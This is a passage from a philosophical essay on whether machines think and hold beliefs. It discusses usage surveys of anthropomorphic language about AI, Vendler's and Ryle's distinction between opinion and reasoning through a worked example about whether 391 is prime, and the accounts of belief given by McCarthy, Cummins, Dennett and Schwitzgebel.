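On the opposing view, "think" picks out a real psychological kind, as "gold" picks out a real chemical one. People used the word "gold" for thousands of years without knowing that gold is an element, and they sometimes applied it to iron pyrites. This was a mistake even if everyone around them agreed, because the word was meant for whatever had the same nature as the standard examples. (Putnam himself became a leading defender of this account of words like "gold" in the 1970s.) Similarly, we learn "think" from what people do when they consider a question or make up their minds. If those activities have an underlying nature, then a machine thinks only if it shares that nature, and everyone could be wrong in agreeing that machines think or that they don't.

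Rapaport's second explanation of "fly" is a view of this kind. He hopes that cognitive science will find the procedures by which people think, and argues that anything that carried them out would also think, whatever it was made of, just as planes really fly. He admits that this is "a big 'if'". We already know from aerodynamics which features of a bird matter for flight. No theory of thinking is anywhere near as well established, so someone who says usage is mistaken can't yet show it as a chemist can show that a nugget is pyrites.

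A single word might also turn out to cover more than one kind of thing. Jade is the standard example. Chemists found that the name covered two different minerals, but this didn't settle whether people should keep using one word for both. "Think" covers both holding an opinion and working something out, so it may well be like "jade". There could then be a fact about whether a machine does either of these, but no further fact about whether it "really thinks".

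### A chess program's pause

Suppose the members of a chess club regularly play against a program that takes about twenty seconds over each move. During the pause they say "it's thinking", and after a few months nobody means it as a joke. Then the programmer publishes the code.

The members might find that the program spends the twenty seconds searching. It tries each legal move, each possible reply and so on for several moves ahead, scores every final position, and chooses the move that leaves it best off if its opponent replies as well as possible. Or they might find that it uses a crude formula to choose a move within a thousandth of a second, then waits for a timer because customers found instant replies discouraging.

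On learning about the timer, the members would surely say that the program hadn't been thinking during the pause, and they would regard this as correcting a mistake, not adopting a new definition. So usage alone doesn't settle the matter. If it did, "it's thinking" would be as true of the program with the timer as of the one that searches, since the members would have said it just as confidently of both. Someone who believes that the question calls for a decision can accept this, because the ordinary use of "thinking" already requires that something relevant to the move be going on, and whether it is going on is a matter of fact. On their view, a decision is needed only where ordinary use gives no guidance.

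The program that searches is a harder case. Some members may stop saying that it thinks only because they can now see how it works. Turing described this reaction in a 1948 passage that Rapaport quotes, where one man might consider a machine intelligent and another might not, because the second "would have found out the rules of its behaviour". In the 1952 radio discussion he said that once people see cause and effect working themselves out in the brain, they regard it as "donkey work" and no longer as thinking. But seeing how the program works is no better a reason to deny that it thinks than the firing of neurons is to deny that people think.

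A better reason would be that the search lacks something. One member might point out that a strong player considers only a few moves and has reasons for ignoring the rest, while the program examines thousands. Another might reply that the program rejects a move because of what it would lose by it, and that this is what thinking about a move is. Both have read the code, but they disagree partly about how people play chess, which psychologists can investigate. They might agree about this too and still differ over whether a search so unlike a human's should be called thinking. They would then seem to have to decide how to use the word, unless a theory of thinking settles it, as aerodynamics did for "fly".

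Each view is partly right. What happens during the pause is a fact about the machine, and the members can be wrong about it whatever words they use. How widely to apply the word is partly up to them. The sensible course is to define "reasoning" or "opinion" first and then examine the machine, since examining it is the harder task.

### How people now use the words

Turing thought it absurd to answer his question with a Gallup poll. But his forecast was about what people would say and believe, so surveys and counts of word use are the right way to check it.

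In *Exploring Supervised Approaches to the Detection of Anthropomorphic Language*, Shardlow, Williams and colleagues (2025) examined about 600 abstracts from a 2022 computational linguistics conference and 49 news articles about AI, published in May and June 2023 by BBC News, the New York Times and the Register, a technology site. Student annotators sorted each claim by its wording, and an academic reviewed their labels. "The model understands" or "knows" counted as explicitly human-like. "The model learnt" or "predicted" counted as ambiguous, because a specialist would read it as a technical term and a newcomer might not.

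| | News articles | Research abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Texts with any human-like wording | 88% | 64% |
| Texts with explicit human-like wording | 47% | 13% |
| Claims with any human-like wording | 24% | 23% |
| Claims with explicit human-like wording | 7% | 3% |

The paper's summary gives 74 per cent for the abstracts, but its detailed counts come to 64 per cent. The figure for news articles, 88 per cent, is higher partly because an article contained about fifteen claims on average and an abstract about six, so a journalist had more chances to use such a word at least once. Claim by claim, journalists and researchers used human-like wording about equally often, though journalists were more than twice as likely to use the explicit kind. Shardlow and colleagues also trained a model to score nearly 45,000 other abstracts, and found that such wording had increased between 1991 and 2023 at every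 venue they studied. The model's scores matched the human labels only moderately well, and research topics changed over the period, so the direction of the trend is more reliable than its size.

A separate study searched news text for "AI" and "ChatGPT" together with mental verbs such as "needs", "learns" and "understands". Jo Mackiewicz, one of the researchers, told News From The States that the pairings were less frequent than earlier research and opinion pieces had suggested. She also warned that some of them only seem human-like. In "AI needs more electricity", for instance, "needs" has the same sense as in "a car needs petrol". The two studies are compatible, because a kind of wording can appear in most articles and still be rare among the sentences that mention AI.

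Neither study shows what the writers believed. Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming came closer in a survey of 300 people in the United States, published in 2024. About two thirds attributed at least some conscious experience to ChatGPT. But that figure includes everyone who chose anything above the lowest point on the scale, so many may only have been unwilling to rule it out. The survey also asked about experience, and someone could consistently believe that ChatGPT reasons but feels nothing. Shardlow and colleagues cite an experiment by Inie and others in which human-like descriptions of AI systems did not, by themselves, change how much people trusted the systems. That is roughly what one would expect if people often use such words without much conviction.

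AI companies have adopted the word "thinking" for their products. OpenAI introduced o1-preview as a model that spends more time thinking before it responds, and later sold a "GPT-5 Thinking". Google released a "Flash Thinking" version of its Gemini model, and Anthropic offers "extended thinking" in Claude. In each case "thinking" refers to writing a reasoning trace, so it concerns working something out, not having opinions. The names are also advertising, and a customer who selects "Thinking" from a menu is accepting a label, as people do when they call a phone "smart".

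In his 2026 essay, Rapaport concludes that the use of words has changed, while educated opinion is "at the very least, divided". His evidence that usage has changed is mostly that people talk to language models every day, ask them for advice and treat them as companions. This shows that people treat the models somewhat like a knowledgeable person, but not that they would say the models think. To support his claim about educated opinion, he lists abilities that experts might reasonably demand, such as acting without being prompted and caring about the truth, though he allows that models may already have some of them.

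His verdict is about right, with some qualifications. Nobody is likely to object today to the remark that a chatbot is "still thinking", and the makers' interfaces encourage it. In this limited sense Turing's forecast about words has come true, though late. "The chatbot thinks the meeting is on Tuesday" will usually pass as well, if the speaker is only explaining a mistake. But Turing's forecast about educated opinion has not come true, because anyone who asserts that machines literally think should still expect to be contradicted, by Stoljar and Zhang among others.

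## Thinking that something is so and thinking something through

The question "Is 391 prime?" helps separate the two kinds of thinking, because it has a definite answer that few people know offhand. A prime is a whole number greater than 1 whose only divisors are 1 and itself. 391 looks prime because it is odd, doesn't end in 5 and isn't a multiple of 3, but it is 17 × 23. One person may think that 391 isn't prime, having learnt this years ago. Another may be thinking about whether it is prime and not yet have a view.

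### Plato's silent conversation

Plato drew a similar distinction in the fourth century BC. In the *Theaetetus*, Socrates describes thinking as a conversation the soul has with itself, in which it asks and answers questions, affirming and denying. When the soul reaches a decision, "whether slowly or with a sudden bound" (in Harold North Fowler's translation), and no longer doubts, Socrates calls that decision its opinion.

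Someone can settle the question about 391 at either speed. She may try one divisor after another until 17 goes in exactly. Or she may notice that 391 is 400 − 9, the difference of two squares, and see almost at once that

391 = 20² − 3² = (20 − 3)(20 + 3) = 17 × 23.

The dialogue's account then has trouble explaining false opinions. If having an opinion is telling oneself something, then mistaking one thing for another seems to mean telling oneself that the one is the other. But nobody, Socrates says, seriously tells himself that an ox must be a horse, or tells himself, even in sleep, that the odd is even. Yet a man who thinks 391 is prime has mistaken a composite number (one with divisors other than 1 and itself) for a prime. The natural reply is that he tells himself "391 is prime" without knowing that 391 is composite, so he never tells himself "this composite number is prime".

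Plato's *Sophist* gives a more general answer. "Theaetetus sits" and "Theaetetus flies" are both about Theaetetus, and the second is false because it states something about him that is not so. For Plato, thought is silent speech, so a silent affirmation can be false in the same way. He calls opinion "the final result of thought" in Fowler's 1921 translation.

Plato's description explains how reasoning can end in a judgement better than it explains the lasting opinion that may follow. Someone who has known about 391 for years still knows it while asleep, when he is telling himself nothing. The description also leaves out opinions that people form without asking themselves questions, such as that there is a mug on the desk.

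### How opinions and reasoning occupy time

The philosopher Zeno Vendler put the contrast in terms of time in "Verbs and Times" (1957). He compared "He is thinking about Jones" with "He thinks that Jones is a rascal", and argued that the first describes a process and the second a state. *Verbs, Times and Objects*, a paper written sixty years later, sets out the four classes into which Vendler sorted verbs:

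- States, such as knowing and believing, obtain for a time without going on or happening.
- Activities, such as walking, go on in successive phases and have no set end.
- Accomplishments, such as walking to the shops, go on until they reach an end that completes them.
- Achievements, such as reaching a summit, happen at an instant.

In this scheme, thinking that 391 isn't prime is a state, thinking idly about numbers is an activity, and working out whether 391 is prime is an accomplishment. Vendler's first test was whether the verb could be used to answer the question "What are you doing?" "I'm working out whether 391 is prime" is a good answer, but "I am believing that it isn't" is not. This test relies heavily on English idiom. More useful tests are based on the circumstances in which a statement would be true.

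Sleep shows the difference most clearly. A man in a dreamless sleep may still think that Jones is a rascal, but he isn't thinking about Jones. When we do say that a sleeping person is thinking about something, the remark depends on what she does when she is awake. If a friend phones at midnight to ask whether a woman has accepted a job, her husband may say that she is still thinking about it, although she is asleep beside him. He could say in the same way that she is writing a novel. Either remark would be false if she never got round to the activity. She can hold the opinion that 391 isn't prime without any such periods of activity. As Vendler pointed out, someone may think for a year that Jones is a rascal without thinking about him for a minute of it.

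The two also differ in whether they can be interrupted. If a woman is looking for a factor of 391 and the phone rings just after she has tried 13, the call interrupts her working, and afterwards she can go on to 17. It doesn't interrupt her opinion that 13 is prime. She might forget that opinion or change her mind, but she can't pause it and resume it later.

Someone working out whether 391 is prime can do so carefully, for instance by checking each remainder, or carelessly, by forgetting to try 17. But it makes little sense to say that she carefully thinks 391 isn't prime. When we call an opinion careful, we mean that its holder took care in forming it.

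Finally, she can leave the work half finished. *Verbs, Times and Objects* explains that someone who stops walking has walked, but someone who stops on the way to the shops hasn't walked to the shops. Likewise, if she gives up after testing 13, she has thought about 391 but hasn't worked out whether it is prime. An opinion can't be half finished in this way. If she "half believes" that 391 is prime, she is unsure whether it is.

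### Building a theory and having one

Vendler took much of his scheme from the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In chapter 9 of *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle distinguished building a theory from having one, using "theory" loosely for the results of any inquiry. He compared the builder to a farmer making a path. The farmer digs, carries gravel and rolls it flat so that he can later stroll along the path without doing any of this work. Similarly, someone who has a theory can explain or apply it with ease, but building it was a different sort of work. Ryle said that having a theory is not itself an activity, just as having a pen is not the same as writing with it.

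Ryle thought that philosophers often mistook a finished argument for the thinking that produced it. A teacher who writes "391 = 17 × 23, so 391 is not prime" on the board is presenting an argument she already has. She leaves out the failed divisions by 7, 11 and 13 and the moment when she lost her place. Her argument may be an excellent reason for the conclusion but a poor record of how she reached it.

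In essays of the 1960s, Ryle returned to the question of what someone is doing while she ponders. He imagined two boys whose right eyelids contract in the same way. One has a twitch, and the other is winking to a friend. A "thin" description covers only the movement, so it fits both boys. A "thick" description also includes the fact that the second boy is sending a signal. The description can get thicker still, because a third boy might be parodying the wink, or practising his parody in front of a mirror.

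Pondering needs a thick description too. Suppose a woman mutters "seventeen twenties are three hundred and forty, seventeen threes are fifty-one". A child practising his tables or an actor learning a part might mutter the same words. She is muttering them to find out whether 17 divides 391, and she is ready to try 19 if it doesn't. Ryle stressed this experimental side of thinking, in which the ponderer tries things without knowing whether they will get her anywhere, like someone looking for a way through country that has no paths. On this account, an exact transcript of the words that passed through her head wouldn't by itself show that she was reasoning.

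### Making up one's mind

In "Thought" (1918), the German logician Gottlob Frege distinguished grasping a thought, judging that it is true, and asserting it. By "thought" he meant a content that many people can share. Aronszajn (1991), in *What are thoughts?*, notes that Frege took care not to use the word for an event in a particular person's mind.

A yes-or-no question shows that someone can grasp a thought without judging it to be true. To understand "Is 391 prime?", a woman has to grasp the thought that 391 is prime, but she doesn't have to accept it. She may investigate and judge that it is false, which for Frege meant judging that its negation is true. She asserts this only if she then tells someone. A pupil who guesses "not prime" in a test gives the answer without having made the judgement.

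Soteriou's *Content and the Stream of Consciousness* reconstructs an argument by the philosopher Peter Geach that making a judgement takes no time. Saying "391 is not prime" takes about a second because the words come one after another. The content of the judgement also has parts, but they aren't stages of judging. Someone who has so far thought only of 391 has not made the first part of the judgement. If judging took time, it would be possible to have begun a judgement without finishing it. But dividing and wondering come before the judgement, and once it has happened the person already has the opinion. So judging is an instantaneous change from not having an opinion to having one, which makes it an achievement in Vendler's scheme. Soteriou adds that nobody can set out to judge that 391 isn't prime, since anyone with that intention would seem to have settled the matter already. A person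 can only set out to discover whether it is prime.

Reasoning may therefore end in a judgement as a race ends when the winner crosses the line. But the argument doesn't show that every opinion begins with a judgement. Soteriou mentions the philosopher Brian O'Shaughnessy's case of someone who gradually becomes more convinced of something. A woman who has ruled out 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 as factors of 391 may gradually come to think that it is prime, without ever making up her mind that it is. A judgement also doesn't always produce a lasting opinion. Someone who checks a hundred numbers for a table may judge correctly that 391 isn't prime and forget it a minute later.

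Ryle was suspicious of the idea of such mental acts. He asked, not very seriously, how many of them a man performs before breakfast, and whether the breakfast bell could stop him halfway between his premises and his conclusion. These questions work well against anyone who pictures an inference as a short journey, but not much against Geach, who agrees that judging has no halfway point. And we can often say roughly when someone made up her mind, for instance just after she tried 17.

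### Four ways of dealing with 391

The first person is a man who remembers the answer. A friend told him years ago that 391 is 17 × 23, and when someone asks him whether it is prime, he says no at once. He doesn't divide anything or draw any conclusion. He had the opinion before anyone asked and would have had it if nobody had. So a person can hold an opinion without any present reasoning. (His friend presumably did some reasoning once, and perhaps he did too when he decided to trust her, but neither is happening now.)

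The second is a program that divides 391 by 2, then by 3, and so on, and stops if a remainder is zero. It needn't go beyond 19, because if 391 is the product of two smaller numbers, the smaller one can't exceed the square root of 391, which is about 19.8. The program tries sixteen divisors, from 2 to 17, prints "not prime" and clears its memory.

This is a process, because it takes time and anyone who pulls out the plug at 13 leaves it half finished. Boiling a kettle also takes time and can be stopped halfway, so the tests distinguish processes from states but don't show which processes are reasoning. Whether the program reasons depends on what else reasoning requires. If it does reason, it does so without being left with an opinion, like the engineer's program that checked the bridge.

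The third is a teacher who reasons from a supposition she rejects. She knows that 391 isn't prime, but a pupil insists that it is. "Suppose you're right," she says. "389 is prime, so 389 and 391 would be twin primes." Twin primes are primes that differ by two. She then shows him a list of them, on which the last pair below 400 is 347 and 349. Since 389 and 391 aren't on it, the supposition must be false.

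In her first step, the teacher reasons well from a premise she rejects to a conclusion she also rejects. Soteriou describes supposing as something we do by carrying on some other activity as if the supposition were true. He quotes Michael Dummett's remark that after telling someone to think of a number, we can ask whether he has done it yet, but it would be a joke to ask this after saying "Suppose the witness is telling the truth". The teacher supposes that 391 is prime by drawing out what would follow from it, not by completing a small task before she starts reasoning. Believing something is different, because she doesn't need to do anything to go on believing it.

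Frege held that we can infer only from thoughts that we have accepted as true. He would have said that the teacher establishes a conditional, that if 391 is prime then 389 and 391 are twin primes, and that she accepts every premise she uses to establish it. In his view, she infers nothing from "391 is prime" itself. Many logicians now treat supposition as a legitimate starting point for inference. On either description, she works out what follows from 391's being prime without believing that it is. She does accept that 389 is prime, and she trusts her list, so the example doesn't show that someone could reason while accepting nothing.

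The fourth person works out the answer and is convinced by it. She sees that 391 is odd, that 3 doesn't divide it because its digits add up to 13, and that it doesn't end in 0 or 5. Dividing by 7 leaves 6, dividing by 11 also leaves 6, and dividing by 13 leaves 1. She then finds that 17 goes in exactly 23 times and judges that 391 isn't prime. She still thinks this that night, while she is asleep. A month later she may have forgotten everything except the result. She would then be in the same position as the man who remembers, with an opinion but none of the reasoning that produced it.

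### Objections to the distinction

One objection is that "I'm thinking that we should leave" is good English. If thinking that something is so were always a state, the sentence should sound as odd as "I am knowing that we should leave". Geach thought it nonsense to say that he "was thinking" a given thought for as long as a beetle took to crawl across a table. But Aronszajn collects ordinary sentences that are evidence against this, such as "You are thinking what I'm thinking" and "There's something I was just thinking, but now I've forgotten what it was". Aronszajn is right about the English, and Vendler's grammatical test is unreliable for "think".

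The other tests still work. "I'm thinking that we should leave" may mean that the thought is going through the speaker's mind, or it may tentatively express an opinion. (The continuous form often suggests something temporary, as in "I'm living in Leeds at the moment".) If the speaker falls asleep on the sofa, her husband can truly say that she thinks they should leave, but not that the thought is going through her mind. The objection does show that "thinking" has a third use, for a thought merely occurring to someone. The words "391 is prime" may run through the head of a man who knows that it isn't and is not trying to work anything out. Such a thought is an event, but neither an opinion nor, by itself, reasoning. So we can't tell which kind of thinking someone means just by checking whether "that" or "about" follows the verb.

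A broader worry is that all this concerns English grammar, not minds. *Aspectual Classes and Aspectual Composition*, a work of linguistics, describes Vendler's classes as basically ontological, meaning that they classify situations in the world, although his criteria were linguistic. *Verbs, Times and Objects* also assumes that his inquiry isn't only about contingent features of English. These assumptions are reasonable, but a sceptic would want an argument for them, and Vendler's own treatment of "see" shows why. Ryle had classed seeing with winning, as something that happens at an instant. Vendler pointed out that a witness may say he saw the killer the whole time the man was in the courtroom, which describes a state, and that it may take three hours to see *Carmen*. One verb can fit several classes, so its grammar in one sentence doesn't reveal the nature of what it describes in another.

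The better reply is that the distinction doesn't depend on English. German has no regular continuous form, but German speakers can distinguish *denken, dass* (to think that) from *nachdenken über* (to think about), and they would get the same result from the sleeper test. The man who remembers the answer about 391 and a woman who hasn't yet worked it out also differ, however anyone describes them. He can answer immediately while driving, whereas she needs perhaps a minute and will probably go wrong if someone keeps talking to her. A community with only one word for both would still find that some people could answer straight away and others had to stop and work it out.

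Ryle denied that all thinking has a common ingredient, which raises a different difficulty. In "Thinking and Language" (1951) he compared thinking to farming. A farmer may be milking a cow, mending a fence or filling in a form, and no single action is present in all of these. The same is true of working out whether 391 is prime. One person mutters multiplication tables, another writes on paper, and a third might arrange 391 pebbles into 17 rows of 23. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* explains that he thought most expressions were flexible in this way. He saw their various uses as "different inflections of the same root", not as puns like "bank".

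This is a serious objection to anyone who hopes to find one inner event that is present whenever a person reasons, but it counts much less against treating reasoning as a kind of process. The people with the tables, the paper and the pebbles are all trying to settle the same question, and each of them chooses each step because of what the previous step showed. A thick description of what they are doing would mention both facts. Reasoning can include many different activities and still differ from holding an opinion, just as farming includes many jobs and still differs from owning a farm.

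Some philosophers also speak of "occurrent belief", a belief that someone consciously has in mind. If a belief can be an event, the line between opinions and events looks less firm. The woman who has just found that 17 divides 391 surely believes it at that moment in a way that she doesn't when she's asleep.

Philosophers also dispute whether any mental state can be occurrent. Soteriou has argued in later work that some must be, because certain states depend on something's happening. For example, a person is in pain only while he is having a sensation. Steward (2018), in *Occurrent States*, objects that states by nature obtain rather than happen. She thinks we can keep what is valuable in Soteriou's account, including the dependence of pain on sensation, without calling any state an occurrence. Their dispute is about conscious experience and doesn't directly concern opinions, but Steward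 quotes an example of O'Shaughnessy's that does bear on them. Someone's knowledge that 9 and 5 make 14 can continue steadily even if nothing is happening.

The same is true of the woman's opinion about 391. When she turns to the next number on her list, she stops consciously thinking that 391 isn't prime, but she still believes it. If "occurrent belief" means the conscious thought, it ends when her attention moves on, and we need another name for what she has afterwards. If the phrase means the lasting opinion at a time when she happens to be thinking of it, then the opinion is a state, and only its coming to mind is an event.

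## What it takes to hold an opinion

An opinion is a lasting state, but some lasting states, such as being made of brass, are not opinions. Philosophers disagree about what else an opinion requires, and two simple machines illustrate the disagreement. The computer scientist John McCarthy attributed exactly three beliefs to a thermostat. The designer of a chess program said that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early", although the rival program contains no such rule.

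### McCarthy's thermostat

McCarthy (1979) argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* that we may legitimately say a machine believes something if this tells us the same thing about the machine as it would about a person. His example is a thermostat that turns the heat on when the room is a degree too cold and off when it is a degree too warm. McCarthy says the thermostat believes "The room is too cold" when it turns the heat on, "The room is too hot" when it turns the heat off, and "The room is OK" in between. It has no opinion about the weather, about who won the battle of Waterloo, or even about whether the heat is on, and it doesn't believe that it believes anything.

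McCarthy wanted a general way of deciding such cases. He wrote

B(s, p)

for the claim that a machine in state s believes the sentence p. To choose a particular B is to decide which states go with which beliefs, and McCarthy listed criteria for choosing well. The machine should believe some of the obvious consequences of its beliefs. Its beliefs should be fairly consistent, and they should change for a reason, such as a new observation. It should do what it believes will achieve its goals, and if it makes assertions, it should normally believe them. We should also ascribe no more beliefs than we need to account for its behaviour, so stones get none.

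The thermostat meets most of these criteria, but only because it has so few ways to fail them. It draws no conclusions, and it never holds two of its three beliefs at once, so they can hardly conflict. McCarthy admitted that we can understand thermostats perfectly well without crediting them with beliefs, and that he did so "partly as a provocation". Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) quotes the philosopher John Searle's story of asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had, and being told all three. Searle thought that any study of the mind has to start from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that doesn't distinguish between them has failed.

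McCarthy had a stronger example in the time-sharing system, a program that divides one computer among many users. If the system won't run a user's program, an engineer may suspect that it falsely believes the user has used up his quota. She can often test this without knowing much about how the system works inside. Talk of beliefs can therefore be useful, but that doesn't show that the system has any. Navigators find it useful to treat the stars as fixed to a sphere around the earth, even though there is no such sphere. To find out whether the system really believes anything, we need an account of what a belief is.

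### A stored representation

According to the representational theory, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor did most to develop, someone who believes that the bridge is safe has something stored in her head that means that the bridge is safe. It is a belief rather than, say, a hope because of how her mind uses it. In *Inexplicit Information*, Cummins (1986) says that to count as a belief, the representation must be available as a premise in reasoning and open to assessment against evidence.

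A thermostat doesn't hold an opinion about the temperature, because it can't draw conclusions from its reading or allow for errors in it. The bend in its metal strip varies with the temperature, so we might call the bend a representation, but all it can do is open or close a switch. The thermostat can't combine the bend with the date to conclude that winter has come early. If someone holds a match under the strip, the thermostat can't discount the reading.

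Dennett used a chess program as an objection to the representational theory. A designer's remark that the program thinks it should get its queen out early is a good guide to how it plays, because an opponent can usually count on chasing its queen around the board. But nothing stored in the program has that meaning. Cummins agrees that such remarks are useful but denies that the program believes what they attribute to it, and he describes several ways it could come to play its queen early.

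The program might consider its least valuable pieces first and turn to the queen only if no other move scores well enough. If its scoring formula rewards aggression, few opening moves will score well, so it will turn to the queen too soon. Or it might follow a poor plan for controlling the centre, which good opponents exploit until only the queen can protect its knights. Cummins remarks that getting the queen out is then really the opponent's goal.

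For Cummins, even an explicit instruction to bring the queen out early wouldn't give a chess program the belief that it should. A program can carry out an instruction without representing it, just as a rubber band stretches when pulled without representing a rule about stretching. The program can't use the instruction as a premise or discover evidence against it. It does keep a record of where the pieces are and uses it to choose moves, and Cummins allows that this record plays something like the role of beliefs. So the program might believe that its queen is still on its starting square without believing that the queen should leave early.

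The representational theory has more trouble with facts so obvious that nobody thinks of them. Dennett (1981) points out in *Brainstorms* that his readers already knew that turtles can't fly, although this had almost certainly never occurred to them. They are unlikely to have stored one representation of this fact, another of the fact that turtles can't ski, and so on without end. Defenders of the theory can reply that people store some general facts about turtles and derive the rest when the question comes up. But then, strictly speaking, the readers didn't yet believe that turtles can't fly and were only ready to believe it, though some philosophers would say that this readiness was already the belief.

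### The state that best predicts behaviour

Dennett's account starts from how we predict things. A cook can predict what will happen to a pot left on the stove from its physical make-up. Someone can predict when an alarm clock will ring from its design, without knowing whether it contains a spring or a battery. To predict people, we usually adopt what Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, calls the intentional stance. We treat a person as rational, work out what she ought to want and what she ought to believe given what she has had the chance to learn, and expect her to act accordingly. Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively in this way is a believer in the fullest sense. Its beliefs, on his account, are those we attribute to it under the most predictive interpretation.

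Dennett doesn't count a lectern as a believer, although his criterion seems to make everything one. We could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and correctly predict that it won't move. Dennett excludes it because we already knew that it wouldn't move and chose the belief and the desire to fit.

Treating people as having beliefs makes their behaviour easier to predict. In one of Dennett's examples, Mrs Gardner answers the telephone, repeats that the caller is coming home early with the boss, and asks him to pick up some wine. Anyone listening can predict that a car will arrive within an hour with two people and a bottle of wine. Dennett imagines Martians who could make the same prediction only by calculating the movements of an enormous number of particles. If they never thought of people as having beliefs, they would miss the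 fact that the caller would have brought the wine whichever road he took. Dennett concludes that such patterns exist objectively, whether or not anyone notices them.

Dennett accepts that a thermostat has beliefs, but only as the most degenerate case worth considering. He doubts that they are about heat, because the same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to different equipment. At most, it believes that something is too much one way. Suppose it also has an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear, and enough knowledge of geography to conclude that a room in Winnipeg in December is probably cold, and that it buys its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. It could then control only the temperature of a room, and Dennett would say that it has beliefs about heat. So his account starts from outward behaviour but ends up requiring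 a believer to have considerable internal complexity.

Jonathan Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* is stricter about simple machines. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many different sights and smells, and no single chemical explanation is likely to cover just these cases. What they have in common is that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it. A thermostat lacks this variety, because one mechanism explains everything it does. McCarthy's partial answer was that different thermostats measure temperature by different mechanisms, so the same description in terms of beliefs fits thermostats that differ mechanically. But the description "device for keeping a room at a set temperature" also fits them all, and it doesn't mention beliefs.

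The remark about the queen is easier to defend on Dennett's account than on Cummins's, because it predicts the program's moves and Dennett doesn't require a matching representation. But another interpretation might predict them better. If the program brings its queen out only when strong opponents force it to, someone who credits it with a belief about queens will wrongly predict how it plays against a beginner. "It wants to control the centre and protect its knights" would then be a better guide. If it brings the queen out against everybody, the original remark stands. So on Dennett's account we could test the remark by having the program play a beginner, though Cummins would also want to know what the program stores.

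### Schwitzgebel's superficialism

Philosophical behaviourists identified beliefs with dispositions to behave. *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, by Schwitzgebel, illustrates their standard with a block of balsa wood. If, impossibly, the block always acted just like someone who thought plaid dungarees were hideous, it would think so too. Schwitzgebel agrees with the behaviourists that a believer's internal machinery doesn't matter in itself. He uses "superficialism" for the view that what someone believes depends entirely on fairly accessible facts about them, and not on the underlying structure of their brain or program.

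For Schwitzgebel, holding an opinion involves dispositions to feel and think as well as to act. A woman who thinks plaid dungarees are hideous is disposed to say so and to refuse to wear them. She is also disposed to feel revolted when she sees a pair, and to think less of a friend's taste if the friend buys one. These dispositions hold only other things being equal, since she may keep quiet to spare the friend's feelings. Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. Being an extravert is just being disposed to act, feel and think as extraverts do, and having a belief is just having enough of the right dispositions.

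To defend this, Schwitzgebel imagines two friends, Trina and Jordan, who share all these dispositions but whose minds have quite different internal structures. If "belief" applied only to Trina's state, we would soon want a word for what the two share, and that word would be more useful because we care about what our friends will do, feel and conclude. He thinks "belief" already refers to what they share.

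Schwitzgebel includes dispositions to have conscious experiences for a similar reason. People want to know what a friend privately thinks of their clothes as well as what she will say. If a woman avoided plaid dungarees but felt delight whenever she saw them, or experienced nothing except the sound of a trumpet, we would hesitate to say that she found them hideous. Schwitzgebel accepts that intuitions differ about a being that behaves normally but has no experiences at all. He would call it an in-between case of believing at best. This is milder than Jefferson's demand that a machine feel what it writes, since something without feelings could still partly qualify as having a belief.

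A thermostat has almost none of the dispositions that make up the belief that a room is too cold. The chess program has slightly more of the dispositions that go with thinking it should get its queen out early. It brings the queen out, but it never recommends this to anyone or draws conclusions from it, and presumably it feels nothing when it loses the queen. On Schwitzgebel's account, the remark about the program contains some truth but would be misleading if taken literally.

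Representationalists object that beliefs are supposed to explain dispositions. If a woman avoids a shop because she thinks its clothes are hideous, it seems unhelpful to add that she tends to avoid such shops. Schwitzgebel replies that we often explain things by dispositions. For example, we say that a glass broke because it was fragile. That is true, but we can still ask what makes glass fragile, and stored representations might similarly explain the dispositions we associate with beliefs. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Against Dispositionalism* (2018), argue for such representations partly from psychological findings. Schwitzgebel doesn't object to this research but thinks it tells us how human beings believe things, not what belief is.

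He also claims that his account handles in-between cases well, such as a man who has heard that a bridge is closed but keeps driving towards it out of habit. Moore and Botterill (2023) dispute this advantage in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*. The philosopher Devin Curry is more sympathetic to superficialism, but argues that the dispositional version is tenable only when combined with an interpretive view like Dennett's.

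### Belief with an asterisk

Schwitzgebel was replying to the philosopher Krzysztof Posłajko, whose book *Unreal Beliefs* (2024) argues that our ordinary concept of belief is misleading. Posłajko says people assume that beliefs are stored inner states that cause what we do. If there are no such states, he thinks we should revise this assumption but could still truly say that people believe things. Schwitzgebel thinks the ordinary concept has both deep and superficial strands, which leaves us free to make it precise in whatever way is most useful. In *Defending Minimal Non-Realism*, Posłajko stands by his account of what people assume.

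Schwitzgebel thinks they should nevertheless be able to agree about machines. He expects experts to disagree for a long time about whether advanced AI systems are conscious, and on his account this would leave it unclear whether the systems have beliefs. But people who work with a nursing robot will need to say where it thinks the pills are. He therefore introduces "belief*", which requires the outward and cognitive dispositions of belief but not the conscious ones. Suppose someone secretly moves the pills out of their drawer. If the robot goes to that drawer, tells people the pills are there, and starts searching when it finds the drawer empty, it believed* they were in the drawer.

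Schwitzgebel also suggests what it would take for a language model to believe* something. The model would have to:

- consistently affirm the claim when someone asks about it directly;
- frequently rely on it when it is relevant to something else the model is writing;
- rarely deny it, deny what plainly follows from it, or profess ignorance of it;
- commonly draw the consequences that matter, using the other things it believes*;
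- keep these dispositions fairly stable unless it meets evidence against the claim.

These conditions are vague, which Schwitzgebel counts as an advantage. He points out that dispositional descriptions of personality traits and human beliefs are equally vague. He also warns against requiring too much consistency, since people are far from consistent. He thought that the models of early 2025 probably believed* that Paris is the capital of France but had few beliefs* about less familiar matters. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it answered iron and then, a few lines later, cobalt.

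He expects people to drop the asterisk eventually. "The robot believes the pills are in the drawer" would then seem literally true, and anyone interested in consciousness would need another word. The meaning of "believe" would have changed without anyone discovering anything new about robots.

### Assent and acceptance

A creature doesn't need language to have beliefs of the kinds described so far. Dennett is willing to say that a clam believes there is danger nearby and keeps its shell shut until it is convinced the danger has passed. But people also commit themselves to statements. In a 1971 article, the philosopher Ronald de Sousa distinguished belief, which comes in degrees and underlies much of what people and animals do, from assent, which only humans give. To assent to a sentence is to accept it as true, which is a little like betting on it.

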